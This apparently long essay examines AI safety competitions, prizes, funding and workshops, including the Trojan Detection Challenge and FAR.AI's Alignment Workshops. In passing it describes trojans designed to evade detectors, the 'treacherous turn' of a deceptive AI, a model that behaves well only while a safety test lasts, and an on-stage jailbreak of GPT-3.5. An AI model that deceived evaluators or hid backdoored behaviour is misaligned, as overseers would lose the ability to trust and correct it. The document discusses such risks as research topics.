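The evasive track had a flaw in its scoring. Teams scored better by pushing the detectors' AUROC below 50%, but an AUROC of 30% is as informative as one of 70%, since a defender can reverse the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and found that, after allowing for it, the winning trojans were still harder to detect than their own. One detector fell to chance even though the organizers had trained it on the same trojans it had to find.

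That advantage disappeared in the final round, where teams with new detectors reached 100%. A trojan that evades every known detector can still be easy to find with a detector built for it.

On the competition's website, the organizers called trojans the closest modern analogue to a "treacherous turn," in which a deceptive AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape human control. Their published report is about attackers, security and hidden behaviour, and doesn't mention deceptive AI. Its readers could work on the problem without hearing the long-term reason for it, as could people at many of the reliability workshops before 2022.

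### The 2023 edition and language models

For 2023, the organizers replaced the image classifiers with language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes two main tracks. In the trojan track, teams received a model containing thousands of trojans. They knew the harmful outputs and had to find the text that triggered them. In the red teaming track, they had to make a model produce specific behaviours that its developers had trained it to avoid. Each track had a division for a smaller model so that more teams could enter.

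In the trojan track, the organizers measured whether the text a team submitted made the model produce the harmful output, and how well it recovered the triggers that the organizers had inserted (recall). Teams found the first much easier. The best recall scores were around 0.16, about what a team could get by submitting random sentences similar to the example triggers.

The gap arose because language models also respond to many triggers that nobody planted. A developer who finds text that makes a model misbehave cannot tell from the output whether it reflects sabotage or an ordinary weakness. The 2023 results suggest that recovering a hidden trigger from a language model is much harder than detecting trojans in small image classifiers, a problem that looked close to solved after the near-perfect scores of 2022. However, the tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly.

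Red teaming was harder to score automatically. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *TDC 2023 Update* (2023) reported that the organizers were evaluating the leading red-teaming entries by hand, a few weeks before they announced the winners at a three-hour workshop in New Orleans. This task probably had a more lasting influence than the challenge's other task. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika, several of his fellow organizers and others published HarmBench in ICML's main track. It is a standardized test of attacks on language models and of the models' ability to refuse harmful requests.

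### Other safety competitions

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google organized a competition on adversarial examples at NIPS in 2017. Some teams wrote programs that altered images to fool classifiers, within a limit on how much any pixel could change. Others wrote classifiers meant to resist these attacks. The organizers then ran the attacks against the defences on images the teams had not seen.

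A team from Tsinghua University came first in both attack and defence. Its defence cleaned up each image before classifying it, but within months Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker who knew how the defence worked could reduce its accuracy to zero. Researchers still use the team's attack method as a point of comparison.

In both this competition and the Trojan Detection Challenge, the side that moved last won. The 2017 attacks were written by people who had not seen the defences, and the leading defence failed once someone studied it. The evasive trojans of 2022 beat already published detectors but then failed against new ones. Because a competition fixes the order of moves, its results can reflect which side had to commit first more than whether attack or defence is easier.

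The BASALT contests at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 addressed a different alignment problem, how to train an agent when nobody can write a formula that measures success. Rohin Shah and his co-organizers asked for agents that could do tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as finding a cave, making a waterfall and photographing it, or building a house that suits its village. People watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the better one, and the organizers combined these choices into ratings.

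Teams could use any method, although the organizers hoped to promote learning from human feedback. The winning team in 2021 combined learned skills with hand-written rules. In 2022, teams could start from a model that OpenAI had trained on Minecraft videos. Engineered rules again helped the winners, but no agent matched human players. The methods had little visible influence on later work, but the evaluation lasted longer. In 2023, the organizers published demonstrations and human judgments from the project in the Datasets and Benchmarks track.

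BASALT also attracted fewer teams in 2021 than a sister contest in which agents had to obtain a diamond. The diamond contest had a clear numerical goal, so teams could tell immediately whether they were improving. If that helped it attract entrants, competitions will tend to favour safety problems that are easy to score over the many alignment problems that are hard to score.

In 2024, NeurIPS hosted the Concordia Contest, which the Cooperative AI Foundation organized with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. Teams built language model agents that had to negotiate and solve collective problems with unfamiliar partners. The organizers tested the agents in new scenarios and found large gaps in their ability to cooperate, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The agents will probably become outdated quickly, since each added instructions and memory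 to a language model that newer models have since surpassed. The finding about unfamiliar situations is more likely to last, because developers can rerun the same kind of test on newer models.

### Prizes for papers

Unlike competitions, paper prizes reward work on tasks that researchers chose themselves. The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 had an unusually large prize pool. According to the ML Safety Newsletter (2022), it offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that discussed how their work related to reducing catastrophic or existential risk from AI. These discussions had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it.

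Earlier that year, Dan Hendrycks, one of the workshop's organizers, had co-written *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to this kind of analysis. It argued that existential risk motivated much safety research but that the literature lacked a grounded discussion of it, and the prize gave authors a reason to write one.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, ran the workshop and gave out the awards, but it is less clear who funded them. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, granted CAIS $1,433,000, mainly for a philosophy fellowship but also for a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022. That description fits the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organizers thanked Open Philanthropy for the prize money. The grant may also have paid for the workshop's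 paper prizes, but its description doesn't mention them.

Even for the challenge, the funding records conflict. In June 2022, FTX Future Fund (2022) listed a $50,000 grant for the same prizes. The fund was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November, about a week after the competition ended and before the organizers had paid the winners. Open Philanthropy may have replaced money that never arrived, but neither funder's description confirms this.

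According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, one of the best-paper winners was "All's Well That Ends Well" by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate. They studied how to penalize a reinforcement learning agent for how far it changes the world, so that it avoids side effects but can still finish its task.

The size of such a penalty matters. Imagine a robot that earns 10 points for delivering a parcel. Moving the parcel changes the world by 2 units, and breaking a vase on the short route adds 4 more. A detour around the vase costs 1 point. If each unit of change costs β points, the robot's options are worth:

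- short route: 10 − 6β
- detour: 9 − 2β
- do nothing: 0

The robot takes the detour only if β is between 0.25 and 4.5. With a smaller penalty it breaks the vase, and with a larger one it leaves the parcel where it is. This problem is central to alignment whether or not there is a prize for it.

The risk analyses almost certainly didn't change anyone's research much in the short run. Authors could add an analysis as an appendix, and few people can start and finish a project between a workshop's call for papers and its deadline. Someone who had already developed a way to detect unusual inputs could explain in a page or two why it might help people monitor a more advanced system, without changing the experiments. CAIS did not expect entrants to do significantly more relevant research while preparing their papers. It thought the requirement might shift their later work slightly, though this was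 an expectation rather than a measured effect.

A change in framing can still matter, because authors who wanted the money had to read some of the arguments, including authors from fields where nobody discusses them. NeurIPS listed roughly 130 posters at the workshop, on subjects as far from existential risk as detecting anomalies in particle accelerators. A fair test would compare later papers by authors who wrote a risk analysis with those by similar authors at the same workshop who did not.

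The 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML offered $1,750 in best-paper prizes, or about $19 for each of its 93 accepted papers, compared with about $770 per accepted paper at the ML Safety Workshop. FTX Future Fund reported a $30,000 grant for three best-paper prizes at a workshop during the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), an average of $10,000 per prize.

CAIS has since offered larger prizes outside the conferences. Its *CAIS Field Building* lists SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks with five prizes of $20,000 and three of $50,000. AgentDojo, the test of AI agents that NeurIPS published in 2024, won one of the $50,000 prizes.

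### What sponsorship buys

NeurIPS doesn't cover travel, so a workshop whose five speakers each needed $2,000 for flights and a hotel would have to find $10,000, more than five times the 2024 interpretability workshop's prize fund. Without a sponsor, organizers have to favour speakers whose employers will pay or who are coming to the conference anyway. That makes it harder to invite a lawyer or a political scientist, so travel money can do more than a prize to bring in people from other fields.

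CAIS published cost estimates for its three NeurIPS 2022 projects: the Trojan Detection Challenge, the ML Safety Workshop and a social event. In the table, the figure for judging and other variable work is the total minus the other costs.

| Cost | Trojan Detection Challenge | ML Safety Workshop | ML Safety Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs, such as staff time for design | $12,000 | $6,200 | $2,700 |
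| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 | None |
| Event costs | None | $520 | $2,400 |
| Judging and other variable work | About $3,000 | About $3,300 | About $100 |
| Total | $65,000 | $110,000 | $5,200 |

Prizes made up about 91% of the workshop's budget. The event itself cost very little, probably because it was online and required no travel or catering. The challenge's fixed costs were nearly twice the workshop's, which is plausible given the work of designing five tracks. The figures are rounded estimates of expected costs and exclude volunteer work.

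Eight researchers, led by Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT, sought a smaller sum on the crowdfunding site Manifund for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They argued that interpretability workshops mostly dealt with language models and that vision researchers lacked an equivalent. They named their speakers, most of whom had agreed to come in person, and planned a practical tutorial on interpreting vision models.

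Neel Nanda, an organizer of the mechanistic interpretability workshops, had suggested that they apply. He wrote that the workshop would happen regardless, but that he was happy to pay for extras such as dinners for speakers, organizers and other notable people. Rott Shaham also mentioned a social dinner when she moved money to the project. If junior researchers are invited, these dinners probably help them meet senior ones.

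The workshop would help connect safety research with the wider conference by introducing a safety-related method that was uncommon there. A dinner for people already on the programme does less to connect outsiders than a student travel grant would. Even so, Nanda's reason for giving money was that workshops help people form connections, find collaborators and build a thriving academic field.

Workshop chairs decide what goes on the official programme, and sponsorship does not guarantee a place. Charities can make decisions much faster than conferences. NeurIPS takes about five weeks to decide on workshop proposals, while FTX Future Fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets and usually reviewed the grants they proposed within 72 hours. Its grants for the trojan and ECCV prizes came through this scheme.

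### Do prizes recruit researchers or steer them?

In 2022, 193 teams joined the Trojan Detection Challenge, and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. The brokerage team's win shows that the format could reach people outside the usual academic groups. Someone without a university post or a record in AI safety could download the data, compete on equal terms and become a co-author.

The amount of prize money may have mattered less than the format. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 175 participants in the 2022 detection track, when the competition offered $50,000. In 2023, the prize money fell to $30,000, but the smaller-model division of the trojan track had 188 participants. Interest in language models had surged in between, so a larger prize might have attracted even more people. The mechanistic interpretability workshop offered only $1,750 in 2024 and received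 143 submissions, which also suggests that a growing subject doesn't need much prize money to attract papers.

It is harder to show that entrants stayed. CAIS estimated the benefit of its projects in research years, adjusted for the researchers' experience and how relevant it considered their topic. A year of work by a typical research scientist on adversarial robustness counted as one. After discounting future work, CAIS expected 26 extra research years from the Trojan Detection Challenge, 360 from the workshop and 150 from the social, which cost $5,200.

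These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. CAIS assumed that half the research by scientists, professors and PhD students entering the challenge was already on trojans, and its calculation implies that the competition would raise this share to about 51%. CAIS expected no lasting change in the research of engineers, who made up a large share of the entrants. So even the funder modeled the competition mainly as a way to get a few weeks of work on one problem, with a small chance of recruiting someone for longer.

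CAIS also estimated that the workshop would have produced 250 research years with $75,000 less in prizes. If so, the first $35,000 of the budget bought 250 years, or about seven per $1,000, while the remaining $75,000 bought 110, or about 1.5 per $1,000. By the model's estimates, large prizes were therefore the least productive part of the budget. The estimate of how many people a given prize amount attracts was informal, so the ratio is more useful as a sign of diminishing returns than as a forecast.

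The evidence that funders try to steer topics is stronger, because they say so. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave research on trojans ten times the weight of research on adversarial robustness in its model. It also considered a hypothetical prize for work on making AI systems averse to seeking power, which it gave 100 times the weight, and found that this would be far more cost-effective than the trojan prize. In *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, CAIS asked for benchmarks that would help reduce existential risk. CSER said that one benefit of sponsoring the 2016 reliability workshop was encouraging leading researchers to publish on AI safety.

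The sums could be large for a small field. The safety prizes announced in the newsletter in 2022 totaled $1.125 million, not counting a separate essay contest run by FTX. More than half of the money was for models that forecast world events, 12.5 times as much as for trojan detection. An academic panel might have divided it very differently.

A one-off prize meant to steer a field is unlikely to change what a team works on for the next few years, because the team will probably not win it and also has to consider jobs, publications and what its members can do well. CAIS estimated that directly funding one talented scientist for a year would cost $500,000, ten times the challenge's total prize money. Funders have more influence when they also define the task or run the event. CAIS was in this position in 2022, when its director co-organized the workshop and the trojan competition, and the workshop's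 four themes matched the research agenda he had set out elsewhere.

Prizes can also correct a field's habits. FTX Future Fund wanted the ECCV prizes to go to papers more relevant to long-term threats than most work on adversarial robustness. CAIS defined the goal as robustness to attacks that people can see or that defenders have not anticipated, not only to tiny changes in pixels. Goodfellow and other researchers had asked for much the same thing at the Safe Machine Learning workshop in 2019, without any prize money attached, so the donors were paying for a change that people in the field already wanted. A prize for a topic that only its funder considered important would better test whether money can redirect research.

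## Alignment meetings held beside the conferences

Charities that fund prizes at conference workshops also fund separate alignment meetings, which aren't selected by a conference or bound by its rules. The hosts choose a date close to a major conference and either invite guests or screen applicants. Attendees hear short talks, join discussion groups and arrange private conversations. The hosts usually don't call for papers, so people come mainly to meet each other.

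### The Alignment Workshop series

The best-documented series is the Alignment Workshop. Its first edition, in San Francisco in February 2023, was not held alongside a conference. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organized it for 80 guests, whom the hosts described as "the world's leading machine learning researchers" (*San Francisco Alignment Workshop*). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened it with a talk on confronting the possibility of AGI. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit founded in 2022, has hosted every later edition.

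| Place | Date | Attendance | Adjoining conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 | None |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML |
| Santa Cruz (Bay Area) | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | None |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 | None |
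| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML |

The dates come from FAR.AI's *Past Events*. The attendance figures come from FAR.AI's reports on the individual workshops, so they are the organizers' own counts.

FAR.AI seems able to attract people to its alignment workshops without a conference nearby. According to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), the Santa Cruz meeting had 160 participants, more than the Vienna meeting three months earlier. A nearby conference probably affects who comes more than how many. In Seoul, researchers from Tsinghua and Fudan universities spoke, and Jiayu Shen of Alibaba presented the company's published rules for how its models should behave (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)). Researchers from Europe and America who were in Seoul for ICML could hear them without making another trip.

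There is no sign of an Alignment Workshop around NeurIPS 2026. In mid-November, FAR.AI's *Events* page listed only two upcoming meetings, policy conferences in Brussels and Washington in 2027. After Seoul, FAR.AI had named the Cambridge AI Research Directions Workshop as its next event. Someone else may be planning an unadvertised private meeting. The series also skipped NeurIPS in 2024, and a side meeting is awkward to arrange when the conference has three sites, so the gap doesn't suggest that the series is ending.

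### The programme in New Orleans

*NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) describes a two-day meeting with a keynote, 12 longer talks and 25 lightning talks. Guests came from AI companies, universities, non-profits and government agencies. Richard Ngo opened the meeting by saying he wanted to connect different approaches to AI risk and concentrate on concrete research directions. In the keynote, Yoshua Bengio discussed Bayesian methods, which weigh many possible explanations instead of trusting one, and called for a network of democratically governed AI laboratories.

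Two of the talks were about supervising AI systems on questions that people can't easily answer. Sam Bowman presented debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which made the better case. Tests suggested that debates helped judges reach more accurate conclusions, but keeping the debates short and simple enough was still difficult.

Collin Burns described OpenAI's experiments with weak-to-strong generalization, in which a small model supervises a larger one. The small model stands in for a person supervising a more capable AI system. Suppose the small model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the large one would reach 80% if it were trained on correct answers. If it reaches 72% when trained on the small model's answers, mistakes included, it has recovered

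(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 60%

of the gap. A high figure is encouraging, but people may make different mistakes from a small model, and a large model might learn to imitate those more closely.

Other speakers looked for the causes of a model's behaviour. Roger Grosse used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if a particular training example had been given more weight. Retraining the model to test each example would take too much computation, so the method estimates the effect from the slope and curvature of the model's loss. Owain Evans discussed out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts it learned in training that don't appear in the prompt. A model that had read about a safety test might recognize the test and behave well only while it lasted. GPT-4 was still bad at complex out-of-context reasoning.

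Been Kim used the Korean idea of *jeong*, a kind of affectionate attachment with no exact English equivalent, to explain why people and machines may not share concepts. Zico Kolter jailbroke GPT-3.5 on stage and got it to explain how to hotwire a car. Gillian Hadfield proposed a national registry of AI systems.

The list of speakers is the best evidence that the series drew in researchers from outside alignment. In San Francisco, people already known for safety work, such as Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Jan Leike, gave nearly all the main talks, while Kim, Kolter, Grosse and Bowman gave lightning talks. Ten months later, all four gave main talks in New Orleans. Kim and Kolter were known for their work on interpretability and robustness, respectively. Grosse, by then at Anthropic as well as the University of Toronto, later joined the programme committee for San Diego. The four may well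 have become more involved even without the workshops, since language models were attracting wide attention that year and Bowman already worked on safety.

Tan goes much further, calling the meeting "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream." But this is the host's praise for its own event, and Tan mentions positive feedback from guests without giving survey figures. The evening social may have reached more newcomers than the talks, because it attracted over 500 people, at least 350 of whom hadn't attended the workshop.

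### What the grant paid for

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 to FAR.AI for the New Orleans workshop. That is about $1,117 for each of the 149 participants, or $559 a day.

This may not be the full cost per head, because the grant was "to support" the workshop and didn't necessarily cover everything. Some guests or their employers may have paid for flights and hotels, and a grant that FAR.AI received from Open Philanthropy that August may have paid for some of the staff time. But if the $166,500 also paid for the social, dividing it by 149 includes food and drink for several hundred other people in the cost per workshop participant. An accurate figure would require FAR.AI's accounts for the event.

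Even so, the grant was about 320 times the event costs of the online ML Safety Workshop a year earlier.

### Unconferences

At an unconference, the participants set the agenda. Machine learning researchers used the format before safety researchers adopted it. Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI unconference on machine learning* (2016) describes an event with two-hour blocks on broad topics, one of them AI safety. The safety block became an introductory question-and-answer session on subjects such as value alignment, adversarial examples and AI weapons. Two years later, Ian Goodfellow and Geoffrey Hinton helped organize another general unconference at Google's Toronto office, days before NeurIPS opened in Montreal. Participants nominated the topics, and several hour-long sessions ran at once (*Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning 2018* (2019)).

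Safety researchers held their first unconference near NeurIPS in 2018 and another in 2019. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022) gives the most detail on how one worked. Orpheus Lummis and Mauricio Luduena organized the 2022 meeting with the Center for AI Safety, and Nisan Stiennon paid for it. It was scheduled for 28 November in New Orleans. Admission was free but required an application and was limited to 100 people. Four and a half of the seven hours were for discussion groups and one-to-one meetings. Any participant could offer to lead a half-hour discussion or give a ten-minute talk, though the lunchtime session had room for at most nine talks.

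Informality also has drawbacks. One prospective guest commented under the announcement that the event looked "worryingly vague and last-minute" and asked whether enough people had committed to come. The organizers apologized for the short notice and added more information, but by then the flight this person needed had sold out. Someone with a travel budget and friends in the field can risk going to such an event more easily than a student from elsewhere.

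Lummis also helped run a safety social on the official programme at the same conference. In *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022) welcomed anyone interested in the subject and suggested topics such as threat models and governance. They recommended Swapcard, the same scheduling app as the unconference, for arranging one-to-one meetings. NeurIPS attendees could attend the social without applying.

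The evidence on what these meetings achieve is thin. For an online unconference in the same series, Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* estimates that participants made 30 to 100 lasting connections. The organizers based this on an average of 1.8 connections per person on a feedback form, so their range corresponds to 17 to 56 people. The people who filled in the form may also have made more connections than those who didn't. The organizers considered the event a net benefit but admitted that their matchmaking was weak and that they needed more senior researchers.

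*What we learned from running an Australian AI safety unconference* describes a separate event that was not held beside a conference. It reports survey responses from 20 of the 41 attendees, or 49%. Between 75% and 90% of respondents agreed with statements describing the event as respectful and inclusive. If 16 of the 20 agreed with a statement, the share among all 41 attendees could be anywhere from 39% to 90%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. The true figure is probably nearer the top, since people at a free event can leave if they dislike it, but the survey can't confirm this.

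### Why hosts choose their guests

One reason to keep a meeting private is to let people speak candidly. According to the event page for *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, everything said at the venue or on the event's apps is off the record unless the speaker agrees otherwise. Journalists may attend, but they must wear press badges and may not record private sessions. Under these rules, an engineer at an AI company can describe a safeguard that failed without having it reported in the news.

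The rules affect the talks less, because speakers in the main room can choose to go on the record, and FAR.AI has put recordings from Seoul online. Most of the extra candour is therefore in conversation. People also talk privately at official workshops, but there they have to rely on each other's discretion.

Hosts who control the guest list can also invite experienced researchers from neighbouring fields. In Vienna, Nicholas Carlini told alignment researchers that a decade of work on adversarial attacks had produced thousands of papers and little progress (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024)). He urged them to choose their problems carefully and work out how to measure success before spending years on a solution. Few people could give that warning with as much authority, and Carlini already had ties to the community, having helped organize the ML Safety Workshop in 2022.

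For a junior researcher, the main benefit is access to other researchers. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes the London meeting from the perspective of a former physicist on a safety fellowship in Cambridge. The author was working on how to tell whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or only stopped revealing it, and had three or four scheduled conversations a day. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who gave detailed criticism of the project. Over coffee, another researcher suggested a possible collaboration after the fellowship. The author thought people were friendly to a newcomer partly because everyone had passed the same screening. This is one person's experience, written soon afterwards, and it is too early to know whether the collaboration happened.

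FAR.AI also publishes three testimonials, which may be sincere but are not independent, since all three people had roles in the events. Anca Dragan, who was on the programme committee for Santa Cruz, calls the series her "go-to event in alignment." Brad Knox, who was on the committee for Vienna, calls it the most productive academic event he has attended for the time it took. The third testimonial is from Bengio, who gave keynotes in New Orleans, Singapore and San Diego.

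### Who is left out

The London account also suggests that it is hard to get in. Applicants had to describe their experience and goals and say whom they hoped to meet, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know the field. The author believed that about four fellows got places, roughly 15% of those in the programme who applied. That implies that more than 20 people already on a selective safety fellowship were turned down.

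Anyone can tell FAR.AI that they would like to attend the Alignment Workshop, but it has no open call for papers. ICML 2024 hosted an official workshop on next-generation AI safety in Vienna five days after the Alignment Workshop. It did have an open call, so a researcher with a good paper could get in without knowing anybody. But screening by paper favours people who have finished some research over people who are only curious.

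At the Alignment Workshops, insiders also decide which outsiders to admit. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was on the committees for Vienna, Santa Cruz, San Diego and London. The event pages for the last three workshops, in San Diego, London and Seoul, list nine other committee members in total. At least six of the nine had spoken at an earlier edition. The committees change somewhat, and Seoul's consisted of professors from Korea and China, but people mostly join them after being invited to an earlier workshop.

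Committee members can also give talks, which NeurIPS doesn't allow organizers of its official workshops to do. In San Diego, three of the five committee members gave talks, not counting Gleave's opening remarks (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025)). Stephen Casper, who studies how to make models resistant to tampering, has spoken at all six editions since Vienna. Each of those slots could have gone to someone the audience hadn't heard before, though he may have had something new to say each time. In London, he spoke about how researchers can help shape policy (*London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)).

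Exclusion matters more when a meeting offers more than talks. The San Diego meeting included a panel of the leading funders of alignment research and, at the end of the day, a panel of safety staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Attendees looking for a grant or a job could learn what the panelists wanted and perhaps talk to them afterwards. People who weren't admitted could watch recordings but couldn't meet the panelists there.

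In Vienna, FAR.AI kept its screened workshop small but let more people meet the guests at two other events. About 250 people came to an open social after the workshop, and nearly 100 attended an unconference the next day, with 18 lightning talks and five discussion sessions.

The choice of dates can also keep safety researchers from attending conference sessions. The Seoul workshop was held on ICML's tutorial day and overlapped with a tutorial on unlearning, the subject of the London newcomer's project. The second day of the San Diego workshop overlapped with the NeurIPS tutorial on human-AI alignment. Bengio spoke at the workshop on the first day and at the tutorial on the second, but anyone who stayed for the whole workshop missed the tutorial.

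FAR.AI avoided this problem in Singapore by holding its workshop the day before ICLR opened. Kolter presented a method, not yet practical, for generating text that people can read but that is useless for training a copy of the model (*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025)). He was due to cover the same topic the next day in his invited talk to the whole conference.

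## Who organizes safety workshops and whether communities mix

Organizers of an official conference workshop can't choose every guest, as the hosts of an alignment meeting can, because anyone with a workshop ticket may attend. But they set the scope, invite the speakers, recruit the reviewers and decide which papers win prizes. A workshop run by a team from a single community can therefore end up as an enclave, even though attendance is open.

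### What organizers decide

Researchers use the scope in a call for papers to judge whether their work belongs, and a familiar term can mislead them. In her 2024 talk, Wiegreffe listed four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability." The narrow technical meaning is research into the causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical meaning is any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers only work from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural meaning covers interpretability research across AI. A language-processing researcher whose experiments fit a workshop's scope could therefore conclude from its title that it was meant for a different community.

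Submission rules also affect who submits. According to ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019), the organizers of Safe Machine Learning asked for only four pages and let authors submit the same work elsewhere at the same time, so an outsider risked little by submitting. But reviewers could see authors' names, which may have helped people they already knew. The last reliability workshop also let reviewers see names. Its organizers set two deadlines, 16 June and 17 July (ICML, 2017), so that authors could get an early answer if they needed one to arrange travel.

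ICLR listed 44 reviewers for the Safe Machine Learning workshop. About 65% worked at universities, 31% at companies and 5% at research institutes, counting a person with two employers as half in each group. Thirteen came from the University of California, Berkeley, or DeepMind. Five people, including three organizers, wrote emergency reviews.

Organizers who recruit reviewers through their own contacts get people they trust, though these reviewers may share their tastes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop outgrew this approach. It received 801 submissions in 2026, which would require more than 2,400 reviews at three per submission, and its organizers used a public form to find volunteers. An open form lets newcomers review, but organizers know less about how carefully these volunteers will read.

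### Why a conference wants a mixed team

Organizers mostly invite speakers and reviewers they know, so a team with varied contacts reaches more of the field. Having different employers also helps with reviewing, because NeurIPS does not let organizers assess papers from their own organization. If they all worked for one company, nobody on the team could handle that company's papers.

A team can be diverse in many ways without mixing research communities. In TSRML (2022), the organizers of a 2022 workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning described their team as diverse in gender, race, nationality and seniority. They said it included people from industry and academia, and some who were new to organizing the series. A group with all of these kinds of diversity could still agree about which problems matter.

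Industry and academia need some help to mix. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, compares how often university and company researchers write papers together with how often they would if co-authors were chosen at random. If 70% of authors worked at universities and 30% at companies, for example, a random pair would be mixed 42% of the time and a random group of five 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵). Larger teams should therefore produce many more mixed papers. The actual share was well below the random rate and grew much more slowly.

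Researchers don't choose co-authors at random, so the widening of the gap is more informative than its size. The gap also doesn't mean that the two groups study different things. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) examined papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. They found that academics led most collaborations between industry and academia, and that these joint papers did not differ significantly in content from other papers.

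### Where the organizers worked

The table covers a sample of seven safety-related workshops, which leans towards interpretability. Someone who organized two workshops counts once for each, and someone with two employers counts as half in each category. Research institutes count as non-profits.

| Workshop | Organizers | University | Company | Non-profit | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML 2016 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
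| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS 2016 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 | 8 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ML Safety, NeurIPS 2022 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2024 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, NeurIPS 2025 | 12 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2026 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 27 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 5 |

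The organizers' employers for 2016 and 2019 come from the workshops' calls. NeurIPS listed only names for the 2022 organizers, so their employers come from their papers and biographies. The interpretability rows are based mainly on a copy of the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop website, and organizers who also served in 2024 or 2026 are assumed to have had the same employer then. The table omits SoLaR because NeurIPS didn't list its organizers' employers either.

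Of the 44 places with a known employer, 61% went to people at universities, 24% to people at companies and 15% to people at non-profits. The other five people's employers are unknown, so the university share of all 49 places could be anywhere from 55% to 65%.

Google and DeepMind, which belong to the same parent company, account for 9.5 of the 10.5 company places in this sample. The other place belongs to Julius Adebayo, who founded the start-up Guide Labs. Nobody in the sample worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, though their staff have often spoken at safety events. These seven committees therefore had much less contact with the AI industry as a whole than the 24% figure implies, though a larger sample might look different.

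Organizers' employers are also a poor guide to their research interests. The Safe Machine Learning committee was one of the more mixed teams by subject, although half its members worked at DeepMind. Of those, Silvia Chiappa was known for research on fairness and Victoria Krakovna for research on long-term safety. Andrew Trask, at Oxford, worked on privacy.

Researchers in AI ethics often organize workshops with people from research institutes that study how technology affects society. The team behind EvalEval, the NeurIPS 2024 workshop on the broader impacts of generative AI, included people from one such institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, as well as from universities and the AI company Hugging Face. At least two members worked independently. None of the seven safety committees lists anyone from such an institute.

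### People who recur

The 49 organizer places in the table went to 35 people. Eleven of them filled 25 of the places, mostly by returning to the same series, which is normal for an annual event. Only Jacob Steinhardt, Adrian Weller and Krakovna organized workshops in more than one series. No organizer of any of the first four workshops helped run an interpretability workshop.

More links appear once speakers and SoLaR's organizers are included. The next table leaves out Steinhardt, whose career comes later.

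| Person | Organized | Spoke or joined a panel at |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | Reliable Machine Learning, 2016–2017; Safe Machine Learning, 2019; Human Interpretability | Human Interpretability, 2017 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Reliable Machine Learning, 2016 and 2017 | Safe Machine Learning, 2019 |
| David Duvenaud | Reliable Machine Learning, 2016 | SoLaR, 2025 |
| David Krueger | SoLaR, 2023 and 2024 | Safe Machine Learning, 2019; ML Safety, 2022 |
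| Sam Bowman | SoLaR, 2023 | ML Safety, 2022 |
| Kayo Yin | Mechanistic Interpretability, 2024 and 2025; SoLaR, 2024 | None found |
| Been Kim | Human Interpretability, from 2016 | SoLaR, 2024; Mechanistic Interpretability, 2025 |
| David Bau | None found | ML Safety, 2022; SoLaR, 2023; Mechanistic Interpretability, 2024 |

Hadfield-Menell was in touch with the alignment community before he organized any of the events in the table. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* lists a talk he gave in June 2016 about designing an AI system that lets people switch it off. Six months later, he was one of five university researchers who ran the reliability workshop in Barcelona.

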